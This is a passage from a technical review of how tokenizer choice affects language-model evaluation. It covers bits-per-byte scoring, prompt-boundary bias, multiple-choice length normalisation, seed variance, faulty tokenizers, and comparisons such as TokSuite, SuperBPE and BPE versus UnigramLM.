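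The loss must be divided by the length of the text the model was scored on. If a document has 10,000 bytes and only the first 8,000 fit into the context window, dividing their loss by 10,000 makes the score 20% too low. Longer tokens fit more text into the window, so the error differs between tokenizers. Meister therefore counts only the scored part of each document. How tokenizers compare also depends on the choice of text. One of Meister's tokenizers had the best score in the main group on mostly English text, but a worse-than-average score across the 31 languages in the training data.

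Schaeffer and Koyejo dispute the claim, made in many papers, that bits per byte is independent of the tokenizer, because untrained models with different tokenizers get different scores, as the English models described earlier did. The best vocabulary size for an untrained model also depends on the language. It was 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, an untrained model using SuperBPE, a variant of BPE whose tokens can span several words, differed from one using ordinary BPE by 0.88 bits per byte.

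They also prove that no score can have three desirable properties at once: only the true distribution gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models get the same score. Bits per byte lacks the third, so it measures how well a model and its tokenizer together predict text, and less directly what the model has learned. The head start that a tokenizer can give an untrained model probably shrinks quickly in training, since token frequencies are among the easiest things to learn.

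### Segmentations that the score leaves out

A string's full probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its segmentations. Evaluations usually count only the canonical segmentation, which gives a lower bound on the probability and an upper bound on the bits per byte. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that the scores of all possible strings can therefore add up to less than 1, since some probability goes to the other segmentations.

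*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the exact sum is #P-hard, which makes it impractical for long texts. Researchers can improve the bound by adding more segmentations. The method in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) starts with segmentations that split one canonical token in two.

Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated the full sum over segmentations by sampling 30 for each text. GPT-2's loss on Wikipedia fell by 0.45%, from 1.1076 to 1.1026 bits per character. The difference was larger for tweets (1.6%) and transcribed speeches (2.0%). For BLOOM, it was 0.1% in French and 1.3% in Basque. Rare words such as "temnospondyls" seemed to account for much of the difference, since the models nearly always assigned the highest probability to the canonical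 segmentation of common words.

Half a percent is small, but many differences between tokenizers are also small. The Wikipedia gap of 0.005 bits is larger than the 0.0034 that *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice* used as its threshold for chance. Two similar tokenizers probably lose about the same amount, so comparing them is safe. A byte-level model loses nothing, because each string has only one byte sequence, and this could decide a close comparison in its favour.

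### Prompts that end inside a token

A prompt can also mislead a model by ending where the tokenizer would not have split the text. Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models*, show this with a language of two letters, A and B, and a vocabulary of AA, A and B. The tokenizer always takes the longest token that fits, so AAB becomes AA / B. Only a B can come after a single A token, because another A would have produced the token AA.

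Suppose that in this language the letter after an A is another A 70% of the time. Given the prompt "A", a perfectly trained model still predicts B with certainty. More training data would not help, because the prediction is correct for tokens, and the token A is never followed by another token A. Lesci and colleagues had to exclude such prompts from their proof that perfect models have no tokenization bias.

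Ordinary prompts can have the same problem. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so a prompt that ends with a space makes the model more likely to predict something other than an ordinary word next.

The usual fix is to remove one or more tokens from the end of the prompt and let the model generate them again, allowing only tokens consistent with the removed text. In the example, the model goes back to the start and chooses between AA, with 70% probability, and A, with 30%. The second letter then has the right probabilities. Meister applied this fix in all tests where models wrote text. Phan and colleagues instead calculate the correct next-character probabilities from the model's token probabilities, without retraining. They tested this on a small transformer trained on a language in which each letter depended on the previous three. Their method recovered the true probabilities,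 while ordinary prompting gave badly wrong ones, including zeros.

In a comparison of tokenizers, the same prompt may end at a token boundary for one model and inside a token for another. Unless the evaluation corrects for this difference, the first model has an unfair advantage.

### Length in multiple-choice tests

In most multiple-choice tests, the software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, either as letters (A to D) or as full texts, instead of having the model write an answer. Longer texts tend to have lower probabilities, so the software often divides the logarithm of the probability by the text's length, and the unit of length can change which option it selects.

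Schaeffer and Koyejo use a question about what keeps mould spores out of the respiratory system as an illustration. Two of the options are "breathing mask" and "lead apron". Suppose a model gives them log-probabilities of −7.0 and −6.0 (invented numbers).

| Score | "breathing mask" | "lead apron" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −7.0 | −6.0 | lead apron |
| Per character (14 and 10) | −0.50 | −0.60 | breathing mask |
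| Per token, if the options take 2 and 2 tokens | −3.5 | −3.0 | lead apron |
| Per token, if the options take 3 and 2 tokens | −2.3 | −3.0 | breathing mask |

If the evaluation software divides each option's log-probability by its number of tokens, two models that give every option the same probability can get different scores. Dividing by characters or bytes instead prevents this. Using the total log-probability also prevents it, but favours short answers.

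Accuracy depends only on the options' probabilities relative to each other. If a model halved the probability of both answers, it would still choose the same one, but its bits per byte on the correct answer would rise. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the bits for a correct answer into two parts, one for giving any of the listed options and one for picking the right option among them. In 49 trained models, switching tokenizers mostly changed the first part, which does not affect accuracy.

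This helps explain why bits per byte is a poor guide to test scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared models that Meister had trained with 85 tokenizers, measuring bits per byte on the text of each test. If lower bits per byte always meant a proportionally higher score, the correlation would be −1. It was −0.30 for GSM8K, −0.28 and −0.22 for the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, and +0.02 for BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences. Random variation in the scores weakens such correlations, but BLiMP had the least random variation and the weakest correlation.

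### Random variation and the number of comparisons

Meister retrained several configurations with different seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.0011 bits per byte, almost the same as in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice*. Test scores varied far more. On MBPP, the standard deviation was 6.4 percentage points among models that scored from 0% to 25%. Under the 2√2 rule from that study, two single runs would need to differ by 18 points for anyone to attribute the difference to the tokenizer.

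Some tests may also be too hard for small models. Meister left out Belebele, a reading test with four options per question, because the 1.27-billion-parameter models scored at chance. On a test with 1,000 such questions, guessing gives an average score of 25%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The best of 20 guessing models would typically score about 27.5%, and this lucky result could be wrongly attributed to its tokenizer. The models trained on general text also did very badly on mathematics and programming. Even after about twice the training, none of the five that Meister checked exceeded 7% on the programming test MBPP, and their ranking was unstable. Meister therefore trained separate models on mathematics and code.

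Counting nearly identical tokenizers separately can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Meister grouped 39 tokenizers into 31 families. Tokenizers in a family share the same algorithm, pretokenization, text normalization, and training data, and differ only in minor settings. The main analysis used 29 tokenizers, with at most one from each family.

This grouping is based on how the tokenizers were built, so it can miss duplicates. Two UnigramLM tokenizers counted as separate families because one had a left-to-right digit rule and the other a right-to-left rule. But for a study of digit grouping they are the same tokenizer, because neither learned any token with more than one digit. Only 11 of their 128,256 vocabulary entries differed, and they split a varied set of test strings identically.

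A tokenizer that does unusually well in one language may do so in others for the same reason, so the 899 results from testing 29 tokenizers in 31 languages are not independent. When Meister allowed for this, the estimated uncertainty grew by a factor of up to 2.8.

Researchers who test many relationships will also find some by chance. Meister's main table has 98 correlations between tokenizer properties and model scores. If none were real, about five would still have p-values below the usual 5% threshold. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect. Meister used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/98, the second with 0.05 × 2/98 and so on. It accepts every result up to and including the last one whose p-value is below its limit. This keeps the expected share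 of false findings among the accepted results to about 5%.

### A comparison with four seeds

In *Tokenization with Split Trees*, Schmidt, Krumdick and colleagues (2026) compared their tokenizer, ToaST, with BPE, UnigramLM and WordPiece, an older relative of BPE. ToaST repeatedly splits each word into common pieces, starting, for example, by splitting Kentucky into Kent / ucky. It then chooses the vocabulary that needs the fewest tokens for the training text. The researchers trained four models of about 1.5 billion parameters with each tokenizer, and repeating runs in this way is still uncommon. The main score was CORE, an average over 22 tests.

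| Tokenizer | Mean CORE score | Standard deviation over seeds | p-value for the difference from ToaST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToaST | 0.263 | 0.008 | |
| WordPiece | 0.257 | 0.008 | not significant |
| UnigramLM | 0.250 | 0.004 | 0.032 |
| BPE | 0.245 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

Both significant results would remain significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for three comparisons, although UnigramLM's p-value of 0.032 is only just below its limit of 0.033. The 22 tests are not fully independent because HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, appears twice. Those two entries account for more than a quarter of ToaST's lead over BPE.

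All the models trained on 5.9 billion tokens, so those with ToaST trained on about 11% more text than those with BPE. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that the extra text may account for the result, and repeating the runs with different random seeds cannot rule this out. They could test whether ToaST's way of splitting words helps in itself by training the BPE models on about 6.5 billion tokens, which would match the amount of text.

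ToaST's lead disappeared after the researchers trained the models further to answer questions. At that stage, better compression meant fewer training steps, and UnigramLM, which compressed text least, had the highest average. These differences were mostly within the variation between seeds.

### Faulty tokenizers

A programming mistake in a tokenizer can look like an effect of its design. Three of Meister's tokenizers, all built from English text, had only 224 of the 256 possible bytes, because the BPE software included only bytes that occurred in its sample. The tokenizers silently deleted any other byte. None of the three had a token containing an opening brace, which is essential in languages such as Java and C++.

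Deleting characters improved the scores of the models with faulty tokenizers. A model doesn't have to predict a deleted character, but the character still counts towards the text length used to calculate the score. One of the missing bytes was the carriage return, which some systems put at the end of each line. It occurred in 3.2% of the code documents used for testing and in none of the 10,001 training documents that Meister sampled. The models with sound tokenizers therefore had to predict a character they had probably never seen.

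The three faulty tokenizers, which were missing some of the 256 bytes, had the lowest bits per byte on code. When Meister retrained one of the models with all 256, its score worsened from 0.371 to 0.399. In a list of 25 tokenizers that includes both versions, the faulty one ranks second and the corrected one 23rd. Meister noticed the missing bytes only after training the models, and kept some of the affected results with a warning.

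*Tokenizer ablations*, the collection of 220 models, reports that one family of tokenizers had missing bytes and removed line breaks, which Python programs depend on. It also reports that SuperBPE tokenizers wrongly separated accents and vowel signs from their letters in Bengali, Tamil, Thai, Arabic and the Devanagari script. The collection leaves out the affected models or replaces them with retrained ones.

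Converting a varied sample of text into tokens and back takes seconds and shows whether the tokenizer deletes characters. The TokEval software runs this test as one of 16 automatic checks, which also cover missing bytes and the handling of accents and digits. The additional checks are needed because joining the tokens restores an accent that was separated from its letter, so the round trip would miss it.

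### A checklist for reading a tokenizer comparison

- Did the models train on equal tokens, equal text or equal computation? If only the tokens were equal, how much more text did the winner see?
- Is the loss in bits per byte, and which languages and subjects does the test text contain?
- Did the researchers repair prompts that end inside a token? Do their multiple-choice scores avoid dividing by the number of tokens?
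- Do the models score clearly above guessing, or above zero on tests where they write the answer?
- How many seeds did each tokenizer get, and how large is the gap compared with the variation between them?
- How many tokenizers, tests and properties did the researchers try, including any they mention only in an appendix?
- Do tokenizers with different names really split the relevant text differently? A few long numbers are enough to check a digit rule.
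- Does every tokenizer return the original text exactly, including code, line breaks and non-Latin scripts?

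## Comparisons of widely used tokenizers in otherwise identical models

Many developers adopt an existing tokenizer instead of building their own, so they need to know how the options compare. Altıntaş and colleagues released such a comparison, TokSuite, in December 2025 and published it at ICML 2026. It consists of the 14 models whose training budgets are cited above and a test of how well they handle misspelled, restyled or otherwise altered text. Most of the tokenizers come from well-known models such as GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. The two most unusual are ByT5, which uses single bytes, and TokenMonster, whose 32,000 tokens come from English text only.

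### Fourteen models with the same starting point

Every model has the same Llama-style network, with about one billion parameters outside the embedding tables. Each trained for 100,000 steps on web text in English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi, with the documents in the same order.

To give shared tokens the same starting values, the researchers matched tokens across vocabularies by their bytes, after accounting for differences in how tokenizers write the same token. The tokenizer of mBERT, an older Google model, puts "##" before a token that continues a word, while some others replace a space with a special mark.

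### The questions and the score

The core of the test is 40 easy questions written as unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of France is", with the options Paris, London, Berlin and Rome. Native speakers translated them from English into the other four languages and then altered them in ways that occur in real use. For example, Turkish typed on an English keyboard has s in place of ş, and Chinese speakers sometimes write in Latin letters. Other changes include typing errors ("doctro" for "doctor"), optional vowel marks in Farsi and emoji in place of words. Including two smaller sets on elementary mathematics and science, the test has 4,941 items. A model's answer is the option with the highest log-probability per byte.

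Altıntaş and colleagues measure robustness by the share of its original accuracy that a model loses:

relative drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

A model that gets 36 of 40 original questions right (90%) and 27 of their 40 altered versions (67.5%) has a relative drop of (0.90 − 0.675) / 0.90 = 0.25. A negative value means the model did better on the altered text.

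The researchers tested candidate questions on the 14 models and kept those that more than 70% of the models answered correctly. This ensures that the models have some accuracy to lose. This selection also means that the original scores probably include some lucky answers. Since luck does not carry over to the altered versions, part of the drop in accuracy may have nothing to do with the alterations.

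### Which alterations did the most damage

The average drop over 11 categories of alteration ranged from 0.17 for TokenMonster to 0.27 for Mistral's Tekken. The table shows seven of the 14 models. "Noise" includes typing errors, missing spaces and scanning errors.

| Tokenizer | Original questions correct | Average drop | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Unicode styling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
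| TokenMonster | 76% | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| XGLM | 86% | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ByT5 | 80% | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Comma | 84% | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 | 87% | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 3 | 88% | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Tekken | 85% | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Average of all 14 | 84% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

Unicode styling did by far the most damage. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes circled, double-struck and other decorative letters as separate characters from the plain ones. XGLM's tokenizer converts many of them to plain letters before it splits the text into tokens. In six styles that this step reverses, XGLM's average drop was 0.09, while every other model's was at least 0.58. In six other kinds of styling, including upside-down letters and hyphens between letters, XGLM's average drop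 was 0.53, the largest of any model. This is good evidence that the conversion step explains XGLM's advantage in the first six styles. But the conversion also loses information, because it turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, and the model cannot recover the original. Without the styling category, XGLM would fall from joint second place to about ninth.

Noise did more harm in the other languages than in English, with an average drop of 0.21 compared with 0.15 in English. Altıntaş and colleagues blame the way tokenizers break up misspelled words. In Turkish, moving the space in "gün sayısı" (number of days) by one letter gives "güns ayısı", which Llama's tokenizer cuts into gü / ns / ay / ısı. Such splitting can't be the whole explanation, because ByT5 has no learned tokens and still had drops of 0.18 in the other languages and 0.14 in English. The models had also trained on much less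 text in each of the other languages than in English, and the kinds of noise differed between languages. Chinese in Latin letters without spaces, which the models had probably seldom seen, produced a drop of 0.53. Keyboard slips, tested in all five languages, produced average drops of 0.18 in English and Italian, 0.19 in Chinese, 0.24 in Turkish and 0.26 in Farsi.

Small changes in notation affected how many of the 14 models recognized m^3 as a unit of volume. All 14 did in plain text, eight did when the expression was between dollar signs, as in the typesetting language LaTeX, and only two did when the 3 was also in braces. Each change adds symbols and alters how the tokenizers split the expression, so the effects of unfamiliar notation and unfamiliar tokens are hard to separate.

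### Why a weak model can look robust

TokenMonster's model was the least accurate of the 14 on the original questions. It answered 88% of the English ones correctly, compared with an average of 95%, so a drop of 0.10 leaves it at about 79% on noisy English text. The model with Llama's tokenizer answered every original English question correctly, so its larger drop of 0.15 still leaves it at 85%. Llama's model would therefore give more correct answers to someone who makes typing errors, even though it is supposedly less robust.

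The score also favours weak models because guessing gets about 25% of four-option questions right. A model that falls from 76% to guessing has a drop of 0.67, while one that falls from 88% has a drop of 0.72. This explains only part of TokenMonster's lead. Based on the overall averages, its model lost roughly 25% of its above-chance accuracy, and Tekken's lost roughly 38%.

An experiment on the model with the Gemma 2 tokenizer makes the problem clearer. The researchers applied a later, byte-level version of Phan and colleagues' method for correcting a model's probabilities. The average drop fell from 0.26 to 0.17, which matched TokenMonster's. But accuracy on the original questions also fell, from 86% to 65%, which implies that the model got fewer of the altered questions right too.

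### Does consistent segmentation explain TokenMonster's result?

Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that TokenMonster did well because it tends to represent a word with the same tokens wherever it appears. Gemma 2's tokenizer has separate tokens for "hello" and "Hello", and many tokenizers also have separate versions with a leading space. TokenMonster can use one token for the word and extra tokens for capitals and spacing. The tokenizer's documentation, *TokenMonster*, describes five modes, the strictest of which aims to use the same word token in "However", "however," and "HOWEVER!". A model can then apply what it learns about one form of the word to the others.

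Some of the English results fit this explanation. Capitalizing the text produced an average drop of 0.14 across the 14 models, but TokenMonster's model did slightly better than on the original questions (a drop of −0.03). Duplicate tokens may also slow learning. *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024) counted about 40% of the vocabulary of modern large models as near duplicates, such as "Now" and "now". It estimated that removing this much duplication could make training about 10% more data-efficient if the duplicates were perfectly interchangeable. Real near duplicates are not perfectly interchangeable, and the estimate concerns how much text a model needs, not its robustness.

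The explanation works less well outside English. TokenMonster's English vocabulary has hardly any useful tokens for Farsi, so it averages 7.74 tokens per Farsi word, about the same as ByT5's 7.72. It can't be reusing whole-word tokens there, yet its drop for added Farsi vowel marks was only 0.21, the smallest of the 14 and half the average.

Other features of TokenMonster could have helped too. It is the only one of the 14 tokenizers that separates accented letters into a plain letter and an accent, so ş becomes s plus a mark. Typing Turkish on an English keyboard then removes only the mark. TokenMonster's model did slightly better on such text than on the original, while the average drop was 0.16. This isn't conclusive either, because Comma's tokenizer has no such step and its drop was only 0.03. Unlike BPE, TokenMonster also compares several ways of splitting the next stretch of text before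 it chooses a token.

Altıntaş and colleagues call their explanation speculation and did not test it. A test would be fairly simple, because the documentation lists vocabularies of 32,000 tokens in all five modes. Researchers could train one model with a loose mode and another with the strictest, using the same search method and treatment of accents. If consistency explains the robustness, the model with the strictest mode should be more robust. Stricter modes need more tokens for the same text, so researchers would also need to compare models trained on the same amount of text.

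### The check with equal text

To test whether the large differences in the amount of training text affected robustness, the researchers trained four models on the text originally used to train Llama's model.

| Tokenizer | Tokens in the equal-text run | Average drop, equal tokens | Average drop, equal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 105 billion | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 | 100 billion | 0.26 | 0.24 |
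| Comma | 170 billion | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3 | 115 billion | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Comma's model is the most useful comparison because it trained on 62% more text than before. Its average drop did not improve, so the amount of text is unlikely to have a large effect on robustness within this range. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on the tokenizer. The check doesn't directly support this, because Comma's advantage over the other three tokenizers disappeared and all four ended up within 0.02 of each other.

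Chance may explain these changes. The equal-text run for Llama's tokenizer used the same text as the original run, in a slightly different order, and the same number of steps, but its average drop changed from 0.26 to 0.23. Three Llama runs with different starting values had average drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27, and individual categories varied more (science notation ranged from 0.26 to 0.37).

The standard deviation of those three results is about 0.015. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but under the 2√2 rule described earlier, two single runs would need to differ by about 0.04 for the difference to be meaningful. TokenMonster's lead over the runners-up is barely that large, but its lead over Tekken is more than twice as large. Most of the differences among the other 13 tokenizers are too small to interpret. The researchers report that most of the differences they discuss are statistically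 significant, but their tests measure uncertainty from the choice of test items, not from retraining the models.

The equal-text check also left out TokenMonster and ByT5, the two tokenizers whose models had trained on the least text. If TokenMonster's model had trained on twice as much text, it might have answered more of the original questions correctly, and its relative drop could then have been larger or smaller.

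### Robustness, reasoning and bundled differences

Most of the questions ask for simple facts, so the test provides little evidence about reasoning. Some alterations also change more than the segmentation. For example, six models got the number of days in a week wrong when "week" became "weak", even though both words are whole tokens. On harder tests of reading and reasoning in several languages, the models scored barely above chance. The test also leaves out programming, for the same reason that it leaves out harder mathematics. Some of the 14 tokenizers split numbers into single digits and others group digits in threes, but elementary questions such as "25% of 80 is" cannot show whether that choice affects long sums. Lopardo and colleagues report that the models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks span 4.5 percentage points.

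The questions are easy only for models with enough training. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* ran the English, Turkish, Italian and Chinese parts of the test on models with 54 different tokenizers, but trained each model on only about a tenth as many tokens. Average accuracy on original and altered questions together was 49% in English and 30% to 32% in the other three languages. The test could therefore hardly distinguish between tokenizers outside English.

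A comparison of existing tokenizers also cannot show which of their properties matters, as Altıntaş and colleagues acknowledge. Even fairly similar tokenizers differ in several ways. The tokenizers of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 both use BPE and nearly the same pretokenization rules, but Qwen's has about 23,000 more tokens, splits numbers into single digits and standardizes accented characters. The models trained with these two tokenizers had the same average drop of 0.26. Perhaps none of these differences affects robustness, or perhaps some cancel each other out.

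## Comparisons that change one tokenizer choice at a time

Existing tokenizers often differ in several ways at once, so researchers have to build new ones to test each choice separately. Meister built 44, nearly all with vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and varied the algorithm, the pretokenization rules and the text used to learn the vocabulary. For each tokenizer, Meister trained a model with 1.27 billion parameters on 9.2 billion tokens of mathematics, code and web text in 31 languages. Meister also trained separate models for 24 of the tokenizers on 20 billion tokens, half mathematics and half code.

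*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (October 2026) selects 25 pairs of models from the same collection, where the two tokenizers in each pair differ in one setting. Because the two papers share a collection, they do not confirm each other independently. Both match models by number of training tokens.

### Digit grouping

The models trained on mathematics and code come close to the experiment that Singh and Strouse asked for. One BPE tokenizer uses GPT-4o's pretokenization rules, which group digits in threes from the left. Another uses the same rules, except that it groups digits from the right. Both average 4.28 bytes per token on a sample of web text in 31 languages, so the runs match in the amount of text as well as the number of tokens.

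Meister also built a second pair that adds NFC, a Unicode standard that combines a letter and a separate accent mark into a single character. NFC does not affect digits, so the second pair almost repeats the first. The table gives the share of GSM8K's school-level word problems that each model solved. It also includes tokenizers that approximate the rules of Claude's tokenizer. Meister inferred those rules from the token counts that Anthropic's interface returns.

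| Pretokenization rules | Digit groups | GSM8K | GSM8K, with NFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Threes from the left | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o with a new digit rule | Threes from the right | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Similar to Claude's | Threes from the left | 22.7% | 23.0% |

Grouping digits right-to-left did better in both pairs, by 3.6 and 1.6 percentage points. But the tokenizers with Claude-like rules did just as well with left-to-right grouping.

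Meister does not report how much GSM8K scores vary between seeds, but models trained with nearly identical tokenizers give a rough estimate. The two models whose UnigramLM tokenizers split test strings identically, despite different digit rules, scored 18.7% and 17.5%. Three models whose tokenizers differ mainly in how they treat apostrophes scored 17.7%, 19.7% and 21.2%, a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. By the 2√2 rule, two single runs would then have to differ by about 5 points for the difference to stand out from seed variation, and neither gap between left-to-right and right-to-left grouping is that large. If the true difference is the average of the two gaps, 2.6 points, researchers would need about eight runs with each grouping to have a good chance of detecting it.

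GSM8K is also a poor test of digit grouping. Its problems mostly involve small numbers, and both rules leave numbers of up to three digits whole. A price such as 1250 is split into 125 / 0 or 1 / 250, but the prompts included eight solved examples and the models wrote out their working, so they could regroup the digits along the way. GPT-3.5 failed on sums of seven to nine digits that it had to answer directly, and Meister did not test such sums. *Tokenizer ablations* makes the models public, so other researchers could run that test without training new ones.

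The results don't clearly show that single digits help with word problems. The three tokenizers with different apostrophe rules use single digits and average 19.5%, slightly below the 20.8% for GPT-4o's rules with NFC. But of two related SuperBPE tokenizers, the one that appears to split numbers into single digits had the highest score of all, 24.1%, while the one that groups digits from the left had 17.1%. These tokenizers also differ in other rules and in how much text their models were trained on. The advantage that *Number Cookbook* found for single digits was in arithmetic, which is only part of solving a word problem.

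On ordinary text, the direction of grouping made no measurable difference. Switching from left to right changed the average over 31 languages by 0.0030 bits per byte, which is less than the 0.0034 that chance could explain.

### Line breaks in program code

A less noticeable pretokenization rule had a much larger effect on a test. GPT-4o's rules let a token contain punctuation and the line break after it. The first line of a Python function usually ends with a closing bracket, a colon and a line break, so BPE can merge all three into one token. The Claude-like rules keep the line break separate.

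The cleanest comparison uses two tokenizers built with MinGram, a simplified relative of UnigramLM. They differ only in whether merges may cross line breaks.

| MinGram tokenizer | MBPP | HumanEval | GSM8K | Bits per byte on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges may cross line breaks | 1.6% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 0.379 |
| Merges stop at line breaks | 21.6% | 15.2% | 23.5% | 0.383 |

The 20-point gap on MBPP is larger than the 18 points needed to rule out chance, and other tokenizers show the same pattern. Meister compared 18 models and found that those whose tokenizer had at least one token joining punctuation to a following line break averaged 7.5% on MBPP, while the rest averaged 22.6%. With UnigramLM, the model using GPT-4o's rules solved none of the problems, and the one using Claude-like rules solved 22.2%.

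These tokens probably do not make a model worse at programming in general, since the MinGram model with the joined tokens did slightly better on HumanEval, which also tests writing short Python programs. The MBPP prompts included three solved examples and the HumanEval prompts included none, so the joined tokens may interfere with something specific to the format, such as recognizing where an answer should begin or end. Meister did not test this explanation.

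The problem did not show up in bits per byte. The MinGram model that did far better on MBPP was slightly worse at predicting code. More generally, *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice* includes five changes to GPT-4o's pretokenization rules, one of which removed every rule except splitting at whitespace. None of the five changed the average over 31 languages by more than 0.005 bits per byte, so pretokenization would seem nearly irrelevant if judged by text prediction alone.

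### Tokens that span several words

*SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) first runs ordinary BPE, in which tokens cannot cross spaces, until it has learned a set number of tokens. It then continues without splitting text at spaces, so that frequent phrases can become tokens too. The sentence "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." takes 13 tokens with BPE and 7 with SuperBPE.

The order of SuperBPE's two stages matters. If BPE ignores spaces from the start, it often joins the end of one word to the beginning of the next, and it compresses text less well than SuperBPE. Ordinary BPE can compress text only so far, because even a vocabulary containing every word in the researchers' English sample would average only 4.68 bytes per token. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, BPE averaged 4.45 bytes per token and the most efficient version of SuperBPE averaged 6.63.

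Liu and colleagues then trained models with 8 billion parameters, far larger than those in most tokenizer comparisons. All had vocabularies of 200,000 tokens and the same total training computation, enough for about 330 billion tokens with BPE. They also kept the amount of text in the context window equal, which took fewer tokens with SuperBPE. Each SuperBPE training step therefore needed less computation, so those models trained for more steps.

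The best SuperBPE model used a tokenizer that switched to the second stage after its vocabulary reached 180,000 tokens. The model averaged 43.8% on 30 tests, compared with 39.8% for BPE, and needed 27% less computation to process text. Versions that switched earlier also beat BPE. The one with the best compression switched at 80,000 tokens and led BPE by 3.1 points, less than the best model's 4.0, so the extra compression did not improve the scores.

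The gain was very unevenly distributed. The table shows eight of the tests.

| Test | How the model answers | BPE | SuperBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Multiple choice | 33.2% | 54.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | Multiple choice | 33.5% | 53.8% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | Multiple choice | 36.5% | 44.7% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | Multiple choice | 29.7% | 33.7% |
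| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | Own words | 60.6% | 61.3% |
| Arithmetic | Own words | 54.8% | 59.3% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | Own words | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | Own words | 77.0% | 70.6% |

Liu and colleagues report that SuperBPE scored an average of 9.7 points higher than BPE on the multiple-choice tests. In their results for the 18 other tests, the differences average only about 0.3 points. The BPE model answered most of the trivia questions correctly when it had to generate the answers, yet it scored close to chance on several multiple-choice tests, including HellaSwag, where chance is 25%. It may have learned many of the answers but not how to handle the multiple-choice format. SuperBPE could have helped the model learn that format earlier in training, which would be an advantage but not evidence of better reasoning.

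The gain may also come from extra text. If a SuperBPE model needs 27% less computation for a given text, the same training budget covers about 37% more text, so the result doesn't show whether phrases are better units to learn from. Liu and colleagues also trained a SuperBPE model with 11 billion parameters that roughly matches the BPE model in text, training computation and the computation needed to run it. In that comparison, the competing explanation for any gain is the larger network instead of extra text.

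The comparison used only one BPE run. The significance tests account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. The SuperBPE model's LAMBADA score was higher than the BPE model's at most earlier checkpoints but fell from 75.8% to 70.6% late in training, so a single run's scores can change by several points. The gains of about 20 points on some multiple-choice tests are much larger than that.

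Smaller models show no such advantage. In the 25 pairs, switching from BPE to SuperBPE under GPT-4o's rules worsened the average over 31 languages by 0.013 bits per byte. Meister also found that SuperBPE scored lower on BLiMP, a test of English grammar (80.4% versus 82.0% for BPE), GSM8K (18.0% versus 19.8%) and MBPP (6.8% versus 17.4%), although the last two differences could be due to chance. Meister's SuperBPE tokenizer averaged 4.30 bytes per token on the sample of 31 languages, compared with 4.28 for BPE, so it offered hardly any of the extra compression that made SuperBPE attractive for English.

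The two studies' results are compatible because the studies differ in model size, vocabulary size, languages and how they match runs. Together, they suggest that multi-word tokens help large English models with a fixed computing budget. In mathematics and programming, Liu and colleagues found a clear gain only in simple arithmetic, so the results give no reason to expect a broader improvement in those areas.

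### BPE and UnigramLM

BPE began as a compression method, and an earlier paper, *Tokenization Is More Than Compression* (Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues, 2024), tested whether encoding text in fewer tokens produces better models. It used PathPiece, a tokenizer that splits text into as few tokens as its vocabulary allows. According to Meister's summary, using fewer tokens did not reliably improve models. Compression therefore cannot fully explain BPE's success, and researchers have to train models to compare tokenization algorithms.

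Three pairs of Meister's tokenizers differ in whether BPE or UnigramLM built the vocabulary. MultiBLiMP, a version of BLiMP, covers 24 of the training languages.

| Pretokenization rules | Algorithm | BLiMP | MultiBLiMP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | BPE | 82.0% | 91.6% | 19.8% |
| | UnigramLM | 83.4% | 90.3% | 18.7% |
| Similar to Claude's | BPE | 81.6% | 91.4% | 22.7% |
| | UnigramLM | 84.1% | 90.5% | 16.5% |
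| GPT-4o, digits from the right | BPE | 81.3% | 90.9% | 23.4% |
| | UnigramLM | 82.8% | 90.8% | 17.5% |

UnigramLM models did better than their BPE counterparts on English grammar in all three pairs and worse on everything else in the table. They also predicted text less well. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice* reports that UnigramLM raised the average over 31 languages by 0.029 to 0.032 bits per byte, more than 20 times the standard deviation between seeds. On code, the UnigramLM models scored about 0.40 bits per byte and the BPE models 0.38 to 0.39.

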